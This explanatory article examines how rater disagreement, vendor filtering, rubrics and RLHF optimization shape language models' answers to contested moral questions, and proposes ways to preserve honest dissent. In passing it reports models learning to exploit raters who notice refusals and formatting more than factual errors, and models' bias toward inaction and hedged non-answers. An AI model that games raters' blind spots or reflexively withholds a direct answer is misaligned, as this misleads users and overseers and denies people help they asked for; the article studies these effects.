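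Results from moral dilemmas can also depend on trivial details. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers, and they therefore rejected earlier conclusions about models' moral views.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) repeated the test of inaction on a larger scale. They wrote two versions of each of 218 dilemmas, so that doing nothing led to opposite outcomes, and counted a model as biased toward inaction only if it answered "no" to both versions.

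| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

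The bias exists in every model, but it varies too much to be an automatic result of training on human judgments. Meta presumably used much the same human data for both sizes of Llama, yet the smaller one answered "no" to both versions more than four times as often. Gemini 2.0 Flash favored action in both versions more often than it favored inaction in both. Lee and colleagues caution that other differences in training may explain the effect of size, and they didn't compare models before and after each stage of training.

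The researchers also picked dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. The eight models answered "no" to both versions of these dilemmas about 30 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for a random sample of all the dilemmas. These models were more prone to inaction on contested questions. Asking them to reason or state a moral principle before answering reduced the bias on average, while asking for a tentative answer first increased it. Because changing the prompt alone can change a model's bias toward inaction, that bias is weak evidence of what its raters preferred.

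### How far the three claims hold

The claim that raters come to favor easily checked answers has the most support. People notice refusals and formatting more reliably than factual errors, and models can learn to exploit this. But LMArena's voters also reward formatting, so vendors' pay and reviews may only strengthen a preference that people already have. In Anthropic's data, raters favor safe answers to dangerous requests, but this isn't a general rule, because people often rate refusals lower. Raters tend to penalize doubt about facts, though some prefer neutral answers to moral questions if those answers have substance.

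None of these studies varied raters' pay or time limits and then measured their moral preferences, so none can show that vendors' working conditions caused the patterns. An experiment that did so would also have to vary the answers' position, length, formatting and certainty separately, because in practice a neutral answer may also be longer, tidier and less certain. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether a rater in a hurry chose an answer for its neutrality or its formatting.

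## How much of the raters' disagreement reaches the trained model

Labels that pass the vendor's checks go to the client, which still has to decide how to handle split votes. In the care-home example, 70 of 100 raters chose the hedged Answer B and 30 chose the direct Answer A. The client can train its reward model on all 100 votes, train it on the majority's choice alone, or drop the item.

### What a reward model learns from a 70/30 split

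By the InstructGPT formula, the reward model predicts that a rater will choose B with probability σ(g), where g is B's score minus A's. If the client keeps every vote, the average loss on this item is

loss = −0.7 log σ(g) − 0.3 log σ(−g)

The slope of this curve is σ(g) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest when the reward model predicts a 70 percent chance that a rater will choose B. That happens when g is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

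If the client keeps only the majority label, the 30 votes for A are discarded and the loss becomes −log σ(g), which keeps falling as g grows. A prediction of 95 percent therefore fits the label better than one of 70 percent. Other items and the end of training limit g, but nothing in this item's data would lead the model to predict 70 percent.

Suppose instead that the data contains many questions like this one, each judged by a few raters from the same pool. B wins 78 percent of three-rater votes, as calculated earlier, and 84 percent of five-rater votes. A reward model that treats the questions as alike will learn 78 or 84 percent, depending on the number of raters, instead of 70 percent.

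If the client drops the item, as NVIDIA did with the widest disagreements in HelpSteer2, the gap depends on what the reward model has learned from other items. If raters preferred the hedged answer on most of those, the model will probably score B higher here too.

Keeping every rater's vote still loses some information about how they disagreed. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, a standard reward model can represent disagreement only by moving the two answers' scores closer together. A gap of 0.85 in B's favor could mean that 70 percent of raters are certain of B and 30 percent are certain of A, or that everyone finds the answers similar and leans slightly toward B.

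*Diverging Preferences* tested how much rater disagreement reward models pick up. It used HelpSteer2, including the items NVIDIA had dropped, and MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 comparisons with four raters each. It found that raters diverged on 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 comparisons and 39 percent of the MultiPref comparisons, mostly because of personal taste or unclear prompts rather than mistakes. The study trained some reward models on majority labels and others on all the labels, then evaluated them on 500 new comparisons from each dataset.

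| | Majority labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that the favored answer wins when raters agreed, MultiPref | 79% | 67% |
| The same, HelpSteer2 | 75% | 72% |
| Ability to pick out divided comparisons, MultiPref (0.5 = guessing) | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| The same, HelpSteer2 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Training on all the labels lowered the reward models' confidence when raters agreed, but it didn't make the models better at identifying which comparisons divided people. The formula yields 70 percent only for an item whose votes were in the training data. For a new question, the reward model would have to predict the disagreement from the text alone.

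### How optimization turns a majority into one answer

If the developer trained the language model to raise its scores with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best strategy would be to answer B every time, because every B scores slightly higher than every A. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this happens even if only 51 percent of raters prefer B.

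Developers normally include the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the ideal result, which for two answers comes to

new odds of B = old odds of B × e^(g/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. The table applies the formula to a model that starts out giving each answer half the time.

| What the client keeps | Score gap | B's share, β = 1 | B's share, β = 0.5 | B's share, β = 0.2 |
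|---|---|---|---|---|
| All votes | 0.85 | 70% | 84% | 98.6% |
| Majority of three raters | 1.29 | 78% | 93% | 99.8% |
| Majority of five raters | 1.64 | 84% | 96% | 99.97% |
| Nothing, and other items favor neither answer | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Under a weak penalty, the first three rows are nearly the same. A client could pay for every vote, keep them all and still get a model that almost never gives Answer A. These figures assume that training reaches the ideal result. Stopping early would preserve more of the minority view.

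The result also depends on the starting model. With β = 1 and every vote kept, a model that starts out giving B 80 percent of the time ends at 90 percent. A model that starts at 20 percent ends at 37 percent, so it still usually gives the answer that only a minority of raters preferred. Xiao and colleagues stress that the penalty passes on the starting model's bias even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

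Other papers also attribute the problem to the training method rather than the labels. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing the average score pushes the model toward a single answer, and that the penalty only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares the worst cases of several training methods and finds that standard RLHF can distort users' preferences more than an alternative does.

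A model that matched the vote exactly might not be desirable either. If ten people asked it the care-home question, it would randomly give seven of them B and three of them A. *Diverging Preferences* credits Sorensen and colleagues (2024) with another way to represent disagreement, the "Overton" response, which covers several reasonable readings of a question in one answer. Answer B resembles an Overton response, but a longer list of considerations still wouldn't give the dissenters the straight answer they wanted.

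### When a filter changes the outcome

These formulas suggest that filtering out dissenters makes little difference when the client's answer already has a clear majority and the penalty is weak. With β = 0.2, B's share is 98.6 percent before any filtering, so removing all 30 votes for A could add at most 1.4 percentage points.

Screening can make a large difference when the client's answer is the less popular one. Suppose 55 percent of applicants prefer A and 45 percent prefer B, and the client's gold answer is B. The earlier example's screening test, with eight contested items, admitted about 21 percent of dissenters and 99 percent of everyone else. At those rates, B's supporters would make up 79 percent of those hired.

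If β = 0.2 and the model starts out equally likely to give A or B, training on the applicants' votes would make it give A 73 percent of the time, while training on the votes of the people hired would make it give B 99.9 percent of the time. The filter would have changed which view was in the majority, and training would have amplified that majority.

### Who writes the rubric

Rubrics change where disagreement can enter. 凤凰网 reports that AI companies grew worried that chatbots trained on people's ratings had learned to sound clever without becoming reliable. Programmers can test code by running it, but few other kinds of work can be checked so clearly. The companies therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write rubrics that define a good job.

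Vendors divide this work among four groups. One writes rubrics, another grades those rubrics, and a third applies them to chatbots' answers. The fourth writes the "golden output", an ideal answer that has to meet the rubric's criteria, which someone else chose.

The person who writes a rubric can settle a question that divided 100 raters. Suppose the rubric for the care-home question gives 3 points for discussing the parent's wishes and safety, 3 for a clear recommendation and 1 for suggesting professional help. If A meets the first two criteria and B meets the first and third, A scores 6 and B scores 4. But if the rubric's writer thinks a chatbot shouldn't choose for the user, and changes the second criterion to −3, A falls to 0 and B still has 4. A rater who disagrees with this penalty can't express that by applying the rubric, and can only report, correctly, that A makes a recommendation.

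### How MoReBench handles disputed criteria

*MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning from Scale AI and several universities, describes in unusual detail how experts write and review rubrics. It has 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria. Of the 53 experts who worked on it, most had doctorates, just over half were American, and nearly three quarters were men.

Each rubric went through three stages:

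1. An expert wrote at least 20 criteria and gave each a weight from −3 to +3. The criteria were supposed to apply to most good answers, whatever those answers concluded, and to avoid relying on any one moral theory.
2. A second expert could add, edit, reweight or remove criteria. The instructions told this reviewer to remove those that "assume controversial normative claims", meaning claims that a substantial portion of moral philosophers reject, and to explain each removal.
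3. The research team checked the result.

If a rubric took a clear stance, the reviewer had to consider whether it also covered the other side's arguments. The reviewer made the final decision on what to include.

These rules would probably exclude both "The parent's wishes come first" and "The parent's safety comes first", but they would keep a criterion that requires the answer to discuss both wishes and safety. This is fairer than a majority vote because neither side's principle becomes the standard. But readers of the finished rubric can't tell that experts disagreed about the principles unless someone publishes the reviewers' comments.

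These rules don't necessarily favor hedged answers either. One dilemma asks whether a climbing team should turn back because a member shows signs of altitude sickness. Under its rubric, an answer gains 3 points for reaching a clear conclusion and loses 3 for claiming that one option is universally correct. If the care-home question were scored the same way, an Answer A that argued for a position without claiming it held for everyone would do well, and Answer B would lose points for reaching no conclusion. However, the instructions let experts accept an answer that only explains the trade-offs, particularly when a human is asking for advice.

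The researchers tested whether their rubrics favor particular conclusions. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote essays arguing for a randomly assigned answer and another argued for the alternative. Their essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This is weaker evidence of neutrality than it looks, because with randomly assigned sides the two averages would tend to come out equal even if every rubric strongly favored one side. A better check would be the size of the gap between the two essays' scores on each dilemma.

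Review also missed many faulty criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, judged that 44 percent of the human rubrics broke the rule that criteria should apply to most good answers. When they rewrote the rubrics to follow it, models' scores rose by an average of 18.4 points. An expert's own line of argument can therefore become a requirement, and a model that reasons well in a different way loses points.

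Zhu and Lazar also had models write rubrics for the same dilemmas. Rubrics from three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 percent of the content in the philosophers' rubrics and added many considerations the philosophers had left out. This makes models attractive as rubric writers, but if the 11 to 16 percent they missed includes individual philosophers' unusual views, replacing the philosophers would remove some of the variety that a panel of experts is supposed to provide.

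### Graders that share one habit

*MoReBench* also uses an AI grader, which answers yes or no for each criterion. The researchers compared several models with human experts and chose GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It scored 76.3 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy and cost $1.91 to run, while GPT-5 scored 77.5 and cost $156.12. At the lower price, a developer can grade far more answers than it could pay people to read.

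AI graders don't reproduce human disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* reports that an AI grader comparing two MultiPref answers picked a winner 73.8 percent of the time when people had disagreed and 73.1 percent when they had agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when people had disagreed (57.3 percent) than when they had agreed (64.6 percent). In 77 percent of cases where people disagreed about which of two refusals was better, the grader chose the one that encouraged professional help, as Answer B does.

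A grader's errors can also follow a pattern that agreement scores don't reveal. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared AI labelers with crowd raters on 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments, an archive of discussions on news sites. They counted how often each labeler called a comment toxic when most raters considered it harmless.

| Harmless comments containing | One human rater | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
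|---|---|---|
| No "you" | 6% | 12% |
| Four or more uses of "you" | 10% | 51% |

Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven language models in the study had this bias. Replies deep in a thread address other people more often, so Haiku's labels suggested that discussions become more toxic as they go on, whereas the crowd's labels showed a slight decline in toxicity.

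Higher agreement with people didn't guarantee a smaller bias. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100, it agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma did (kappa of 0.31 against 0.26). But Haiku's ratings showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma's and the crowd's showed it falling, so a vendor choosing between the two by agreement rate would have picked the one that got the trend wrong.

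Human raters have odd habits too, but their habits differ, so a second rater can sometimes correct the first. A single AI grader applies its habit to every item. This particular habit may not affect chatbot training much, since Yue and Vance didn't find it when Haiku labeled conversations between people and chatbots. A grader that did have it there would penalize direct advice, which tends to address the user as "you".

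### What trained models' views reveal

Early measurements found less variety in models than in people. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with public opinion and, according to Xiao and colleagues' summary, found that models often put more than 99 percent of their probability on the most common view. The formulas predict this for strong optimization, but the result doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

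*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked when models' views changed during training. The researchers asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training on example answers had the strongest effect. A small Llama model's neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points when the examples came from real chatbot conversations. With a set of synthetic examples, neutral answers barely changed and supportive ones rose by 15 points.

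Preference training came next and usually changed the model's values less. The preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets tended to express similar values, so choosing between them taught the model little about values. The effect also depended on the algorithm. The table shows how answers about immigration changed after training on the same preference data with three common methods.

| Training method | Supportive | Neutral | Opposed |
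|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +11 points | −10 | 0 |
| DPO | +2 | −12 | +10 |
| SimPO | +18 | −17 | −1 |

SimPO raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points, so Bhatia and colleagues' description of these changes as minimal is debatable. DPO turned most of the lost neutral answers into opposed ones, while the other two methods turned them into supportive ones. A researcher who saw only the finished models might wrongly conclude that different raters had trained them.

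If commercial models behave similarly, filters on ideal answers could matter more than filters on preference comparisons. Several raters can judge the same comparison and have their split recorded, but an ideal answer often has one writer and perhaps a reviewer. If the reviewer rejects a direct answer to the care-home question and accepts a hedged one, the example contains no record of the disagreement.

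### Causes other than the vendor's filters

A model may give hedged or one-sided answers for reasons unrelated to vendors. One possible cause is pretraining, the first stage of learning from text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that training texts lean left and that the political stances in those texts correlate strongly with models' behavior. In most models, the correlation already exists after pretraining alone.

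*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used a better design for separating causes. It trained different pretrained models on each other's instruction data and tested whether the resulting cognitive biases depended more on the pretrained model or on the data. They depended mostly on the pretrained model.

Geopolitical opinions seem to follow a different pattern. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven pretrained models with their chatbot versions by asking which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. Most of the pretrained models were nearly neutral, and six of the seven chatbots had moved in the direction expected from their developer's home country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to favoring China by about 18 to 1.

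The experiment doesn't separate the raters' influence from that of the developer's rules, example answers or algorithm, all of which are introduced after pretraining, even though the paper's title puts the blame on humans. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that the pretrained models may have had opinions that the study's questions didn't bring out.

These results can all be true, because the studies measured different things. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found both patterns in one experiment. The bias it calls deep was mostly set in pretraining, while the bias it calls shallow kept growing afterward. On its overall measure, bias rose from 35.8 percent after training on example answers to 46.2 percent after preference training, then to 51.5 percent after a stage whose rewards come from a program that checks the answers. Raters' preferences don't supply those rewards,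 so something else presumably caused the final increase.

The developer's written rules are another cause. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and the company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. If such a document required models to stay neutral on family decisions, a model could learn to prefer Answer B even if no rater had ever compared it with Answer A.

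### OpenAI's comparison with the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) checks the company's rules against public opinion, using a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjective matters, with four possible answers to each. OpenAI had chosen three of the answers to reflect different opinions on how best to respond, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. People ranked the answers by their own preference, explained their choices and wrote rubric criteria.

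OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time on average. They agreed often on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes drawn from people's feedback, postponed others and rejected some.

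The average doesn't show who disagreed. Agreement would be 80 percent if everyone rejected a fifth of the model's choices, but also if four-fifths of people accepted every choice and the rest rejected them all. In the second case, the rules would conflict with the views of the same minority every time. OpenAI acknowledges that disagreements between participants can reveal cultural divides, and leaves studying them to future work.

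Other reasons for caution are that every participant had to read English and that OpenAI chose the prompts. GPT-5 Thinking was also an imperfect stand-in for the Model Spec, because earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how it read the rules. Some of the 80 percent may therefore come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

Still, in this exercise OpenAI asked people what they preferred and used their disagreement to reconsider the rule, whereas a vendor normally questions a rater who disagrees with a gold answer. A dissenting view could reach the model through a change in the Model Spec, even if other labels would have outweighed it in training. But the change also had to pass an internal review, in which OpenAI considered product plans and safety policy as well as the survey.

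### What a decisive test would need

None of these studies compares models trained on data from the same raters with and without a vendor's filters. An experiment that did so could work as follows:

1. Recruit a large pool without a screening test and pay everyone a flat rate to give their own views on both clear and contested items. Add some simulated spam raters, so that the researchers know which labels are careless.
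2. Make several copies of the labels. Apply only the screening test to one copy, only hidden test questions to another, only an agreement filter to a third and only reviewers' changes to a fourth. Apply all of them to a fifth, and leave one copy unfiltered.
3. For each copy that loses labels, make another that loses the same number at random. Otherwise, a difference between models could come from the amount of data.
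4. Randomly assign other raters from the same pool to work with timers, accuracy bonuses or feedback on test questions. These affect what people answer, so researchers can't add them to existing labels afterward.
5. Train the same starting model on each set, with the same rules and algorithm, and repeat the training several times to measure how much results vary by chance.

The researchers would then ask each model new contested questions and compare its answers with the unfiltered pool's views and the client's rules. They would need to include some questions that split the pool almost evenly and some on which most people rejected the client's answer. If they used only questions like the original care-home example, strong optimization could produce nearly the same answer from every dataset and hide the filters' effect. They would also check the reward models' scores to see whether there was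 a difference before optimization.

A small open model would be enough for a first version. Testing the filters that vendors actually use would be harder, because outside researchers would need the rejected labels and the reasons for rejecting them. Scale AI didn't show OpenAI those details even when OpenAI was its client.

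## Quality control that keeps honest disagreement

Clients can choose better filters without first knowing how much filtering changes a trained model. Several methods can catch careless raters without treating moral disagreement as an error, and clients can combine them.

### Attention checks with verifiable answers

The simplest change is to score raters only on items whose answers anyone can verify, and never on contested ones. Some survey researchers test respondents this way. *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?* (Berinsky, Margolis and Sances, 2014) examines attention checks called Screeners. One begins with a paragraph about how people make decisions, includes an instruction partway through to select both red and green, and ends with a question about the respondent's favorite color. People who skip to the question miss the instruction and pick the color they like.

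*Methods to Identify Inattentive Respondents* (2015), the researchers' summary, reports that between 60 and 70 percent of respondents passed a Screener, a question that checks attention, depending on which one they were asked. Those who failed also gave worse data. On two policy questions a high number meant a liberal answer, and on a third it meant a conservative one. People who had failed a Screener were less likely to notice the switch, so their political views looked inconsistent.

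Attention checks also change who remains in the pool. Women and older people were more likely to pay attention, and Black respondents were less likely to. Suppose a group makes up 15 percent of a pool, and 55 percent of its members pass, compared with 70 percent of everyone else. If the vendor removes everyone who fails, the group's share drops to 12 percent, even though the check didn't measure opinions. Berinsky and colleagues therefore encourage researchers to publish results for both attentive and inattentive respondents. They also recommend using several Screeners, because using only one improves the data less effectively. Raters whose income depends on passing would probably fail less often than survey respondents, so the checks could change the makeup of the pool less.

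Keeping every rater distorts the results too. A study in Li (2022), a Caltech thesis, shows that ignoring inattention gives researchers a biased picture of political attitudes. This can happen when random clicks make dissent look more common than it is. In the care-home example, answer A gets 30 percent of the votes from all 100 raters, but only 20 percent from the 75 who read carefully and understood the rulebook.

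For paid raters, the red-and-green question may be too easy to spot. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, conclude from a mathematical model that test questions should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary tasks. They used a reward model to select such questions from preference data and tested them on raters recruited through the site Prolific. The questions revealed the raters' behavior more effectively than instructed checks did.

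Contested items are also poor tests for spam raters. If a test has ten questions that attentive raters get right 98 percent of the time, and the pass mark is nine, about 98 percent of attentive raters pass and 1 percent of random clickers do. If the items were contested and attentive raters matched the gold answers only 70 percent of the time, the test would need more than 100 questions to separate the two groups equally well, and raters who consistently disagreed with the gold answers would still fail.

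On a family-advice project, an attention item could pair a sensible reply with one about the wrong problem, such as a father's driving when the user asked about a mother's care home. People who prefer direct answers and people who prefer hedged ones would both choose the sensible reply. The item would still catch raters who click at random, whereas a contested question can't if both answers are accepted, as Appen allows. The vendor has to write these items and replace them as raters learn to recognize them. The items also can't show whether a rater who read both replies thought seriously about the moral question.

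### Checking raters against themselves

*How Humans Help LLMs*, which argues that checking raters against experts works poorly for preferences, proposes measuring whether raters are consistent with themselves.

A vendor could do this by showing a rater the care-home comparison twice, several days apart, with the two answers in swapped positions. An honest dissenter would choose A both times. A random clicker would match their earlier choice half the time, and someone who always clicks the first answer would never match it. If a rater with stable views reads a share η of the items and clicks at random on the rest, the chance of a match is

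η² + (1 − η²)/2

That comes to 100 percent for a rater who reads every item, 82 percent for one who reads four-fifths of them and 62.5 percent for one who reads half.

The vendor pays twice for every repeated item, and some raters will remember their first answer. A careful rater may change their mind about a close call. A rater who always picks the longer answer would look perfectly consistent, so the vendor would still need attention items.

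### How NUTMEG separates groups from spam

MACE, the statistical model that gave an honest dissenter a competence of 0.43, assumes that each item has one true label. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) instead allows each item one true label per group of raters and keeps the rest of the formula the same.

Suppose the vendor in the earlier 20-item example knows which raters belong to the group that prefers direct answers. The group's true label on the eight contested items is then A, so the dissenter matches the group's true labels on all 20 items and gets a competence of 1. A group member who clicks A every time misses the six clear items whose answer is B and still gets a competence of 0.

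Ivey and colleagues tested the model on simulated data, where they knew every rater's real opinion. They created 150 raters, with 80 percent in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels. Each item got five labels. They varied the share of items that divided the groups from 0 to 100 percent, and the average rate of spamming, simulated as random labels, from 0 to 25 percent.

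MACE, majority vote and three other methods got worse at recovering the minority's opinions as the groups disagreed on more items. NUTMEG recovered most of the opinions of both groups. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with their real competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

NUTMEG was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, and its accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22 percent as spamming rose from 0 to 25 percent. The main reason is that there are too few labels from the minority. When a fifth of the raters belong to the minority, an item with five labels has one from that group on average, and about a third of items have none (0.8⁵ = 0.33). If an item's only minority label is a random click, nothing else on that item shows what the group thinks.

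Each item needs far more labels when the minority group is smaller. With 10 percent spamming and disagreement on 20 percent of items, five labels per item were enough for 92 percent accuracy when the minority was 30 percent of the pool. For a 10 percent minority, even 15 labels weren't enough. About a fifth of items would have no label from that group (0.9¹⁵ = 0.21). Ivey and colleagues recommend recruiting enough people from each group instead of just buying more labels.

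The simulation favors NUTMEG because the simulated raters follow NUTMEG's own assumptions, including that everyone in a group shares one opinion. Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real data by using its labels to train classifiers that predicted how people of different ages, races, genders and education levels would rate a text. The labels improved predictions about politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness, perhaps because opinions on offensiveness didn't follow those groupings.

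Dissent on the care-home question might not depend on raters' demographic groups either. If the 15 dissenters were spread evenly across ages and backgrounds, most people in every group would prefer B, and NUTMEG would mark the dissenters down as MACE does. Ivey and colleagues suggest that vendors could instead group raters by how they label, but they didn't test this. The risk is that raters who always click the first answer also label alike and could end up with their own group. Using demographic groups requires collecting personal data, which vendors sometimes refuse to share with clients.

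### Paying by the Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum changes what raters earn for an unpopular answer. It asks them for their own view and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer, then pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, give the score for a rater who chooses answer j as

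score = log(x_j / y_j) + α × Σ x_k log(p_k / x_k)

Here x_j is the share of raters who chose j, and y_j is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for j. The sum covers all possible answers, and p_k is the rater's own prediction for answer k. The first part rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions. The weight α is positive, and Frank and colleagues set it to 1.

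Suppose 100 careful raters judge the care-home question. Eighty choose B and predict that 10 percent of raters will choose A. The other 20 choose A and predict that 30 percent will, because people who hold a view tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't.

| Answer | Share predicted (geometric mean) | Share who chose it | First part of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 20% | +0.47 |
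| B | 86% | 80% | −0.07 |

The second part lowers everyone's score by less than 0.05. A dissenter who switched to B would lose more than half a point, but would earn more by switching if raters got a bonus for agreement.

B's supporters would also have scored higher by choosing A, but they had no reason to expect that. They thought 90 percent of raters would choose B and knew that some people would predict less, so they expected B to be more common than predicted. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody expects to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that raters start with the same beliefs about the population and differ only because of their own opinions. If a vendor showed raters their scores after each batch, B's supporters might learn to claim views they don't hold.

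Frank and colleagues tried the method on thousands of MTurk workers. In one experiment, people flipped a coin five times and got a cent for every heads they reported. Honest reports would have averaged 50 percent tails, but without the truth serum, 43 percent of reported flips were tails. When the researchers told another group that an algorithm would measure their honesty and that the top third would get 50 cents, the figure rose to 47 percent.

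The researchers didn't explain the formula, so the claim that an algorithm could detect honesty may have produced the effect. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, calls this approach the "intimidation method" and points out that it would work without any formula if people believed the claim. In a similar experiment with dice, showing people their scores as they answered made no significant difference.

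Intimidation can greatly change the answers people give to look good. Lehmann describes an experiment by Weaver and Prelec (2013) in which people donated 44 percent of their earnings when the donation was real. People asked only what they would donate said 77 percent, but a group told that honesty would pay said 47 percent. This result is encouraging for moral questions, where raters may also give the answer that sounds best.

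Even so, after reviewing more than 25 such methods, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend any of them for practical use. Most are hard to explain to participants, and many have other equilibria in which people lie and earn at least as much. Gao and colleagues (2014) tested a simpler relative of the truth serum on MTurk workers, who played repeatedly and soon coordinated on false reports that paid better. Workers on a flat rate were more honest. The same coordination could happen among raters, since they also repeat the same kind of task and some of them talk to each other.

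The truth serum also needs a large pool. With five raters per item, an answer's share can only be a multiple of 20 percent, and about a third of the time nobody would choose A. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies a related method to language models, calls the assumption of shared starting beliefs the biggest practical barrier. It proves that a large and diverse enough pool can make up for different starting beliefs, but a vendor that had screened out dissenters would have a less diverse pool. The payments also wouldn't protect dissenters if the vendor kept removing people for failing to match gold answers on contested items.

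### How many raters each item needs

A client that wants to learn how raters disagree has to keep every rater's label and collect enough of them. If 20 percent of careful raters prefer A on the care-home question, the number of raters affects what the client can see:

| Raters | Chance that nobody chooses A | Typical error in A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 23 points |
| 5 | 33% | 18 points |
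| 10 | 11% | 13 points |
| 20 | 1% | 9 points |
| 50 | Almost 0% | 6 points |

Korn, Welty and colleagues at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied the trade-off between rating more items and using more raters (*Building better AI benchmarks*, 2026). They used real ratings of toxic comments, unsafe chatbot conversations and other material to simulate thousands of ways to spend a labeling budget. For each one, they checked whether the labels could reliably show which of two models was closer to people's judgments.

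The usual one to five raters per item often weren't enough, and reliable results that reflected the range of opinion often took more than ten. A client that only wants to know how often a model matches the majority generally does better to label more items. With the right balance between items and raters per item, about 1,000 labels in total could be enough. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites Dorner and Hardt's contrasting result that, for some comparisons between two options, a large enough budget can be better spent on new items than on relabeling old ones.

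A follow-up study, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some of these numbers are too low. It took into account that the same person rates many items. A strict rater tends to be strict throughout, so a client learns less from 20 labels by that person than from 20 labels by different people. On one measure of the spread of opinion, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for DICES-350 and from 9 to 20 for a dataset of toxic comments. The total labels needed for the toxic comments rose two- to fivefold on most measures. To make this correction, a client needs a permanent anonymous ID for each rater, which public datasets often leave out.

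Those studies are about testing models. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) looks at training, using a dataset in which 100 people judged how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it. About ten labels per item gave a model most of the available improvement in matching the spread of answers, but the model needed 20 to 50 to learn which items divide people. The reward models in *Diverging Preferences* were trained on datasets with only three to five raters per item, which may help explain why they couldn't pick out divided comparisons even when trained on all the labels. Kohli expects the thresholds to vary from task to task, so moral advice may need different numbers.

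A client can limit the cost by adding raters only for contested items. At the $3 per label used earlier, 10,000 comparisons cost $90,000 with three raters per comparison. Using 20 raters on 200 contested comparisons would add $10,200, or 11 percent. The client should choose those items by topic, not by whether the first three raters disagree, because three raters will often agree even on an item that divides the full rater pool.

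Adding raters doesn't help if the vendor then filters out the dissenters. The client would also have to limit how many raters the vendor can remove for their labels alone, for instance to the 5 percent that Fleisig and colleagues suggest.

### Separate fields for the rule and the rater's view

The client could ask raters two questions about the care-home item instead of one: "Which answer does the rulebook favor?" and "Which answer do you think is better?" The vendor would score only the answer to the first.

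| Rater | What the rulebook favors | The rater's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the client | B | B |
| Honest dissenter | B | A |
| Misread the rulebook | A | A or B |
| Clicks at random | A or B | A or B |

Asking both questions separates raters who disagree with the rule from raters who misread it. It can't identify someone clicking at random from one item, but attention checks can. In the example with 100 raters, the 75 who read and understood the rule would all answer B to the first question, and 15 of them would answer A to the second. The client could train its model to follow the rule and still know that a fifth of the raters who understood the rule disagree with it.

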